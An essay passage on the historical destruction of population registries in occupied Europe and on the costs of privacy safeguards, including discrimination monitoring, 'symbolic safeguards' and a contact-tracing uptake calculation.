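When other safeguards have failed, people can still destroy the data. On 27 March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance dressed as policemen entered Amsterdam's population registry, drugged the guards and set off explosives among the cards. Sympathetic firefighters did further damage by using more water than they needed. The attack destroyed only about 15% of the records, by the usual estimate. The Germans executed twelve of the people involved.

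On 11 April 1944, British aircraft bombed Kleykamp, a villa in The Hague that held the central archive of identity-card records. The resistance had asked for the raid because officials could use the archive to expose forged cards. The bombs destroyed many but not all of the records and killed about sixty people, most of them Dutch staff. The municipalities still had their own registers in other buildings.

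Both attacks came late. By March 1943 the deportations had been running for eight months, and the last big round-up of Jews in Amsterdam took place that September. The raid on Kleykamp could still help people in hiding and members of the resistance, but by then the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would deport.

Destroying the lists earlier does not always work either. In Athens, the Germans ordered a new registration to replace the lists the Italians had destroyed. Tammes writes that the SS had no lists in the part of France Italy had occupied, so it seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. This was slower and cruder than going from address to address, and it could not identify women, but it still sent people to their deaths.

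Automatic deletion, as in DP-3T, doesn't depend on anyone noticing in time that the government is becoming dangerous.

### What safeguards cost

Leaving race or religion out of the data makes discrimination harder to prove. Seltzer and Anderson note that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed questions, because programmes to correct past discrimination need the figures. Amsterdam's welfare department discovered that SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged foreigners more often, which it could not have done without knowing applicants' nationality.

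Persecutors can use that argument too. Leaders of Rwanda's Hutu movement did so in the 1950s to defend the ethnic label on identity papers. A survey of a few thousand people could have measured the Tutsi share of public posts without labelling everyone. For many questions about discrimination, a sample is the better compromise, though it may be too small to show what is happening in one town or to one small group.

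False reassurance is a less obvious harm. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for procedures that make a system look accountable without really restricting it, such as search logs that accept "investigation" as a reason. A system also collects more data when people trust its safeguards. Suppose a promise of privacy raises use of a centralised contact-tracing app from 40% of the population to 80%. Because the app records a meeting only if both people use it, the share of meetings recorded rises from about 16% to 64%. If the government then breaks its promise, it can search four times as many meetings as it could have without the promise.

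Sania and colleagues recommend that developers assume governments will repurpose public systems, and that developers build in technical limits from the start, because users can ignore a rule. They also want officials to decide before a trial which results would make them abandon a system. Deciding in advance would make it easier to withdraw a system that performs badly, as Amsterdam did.
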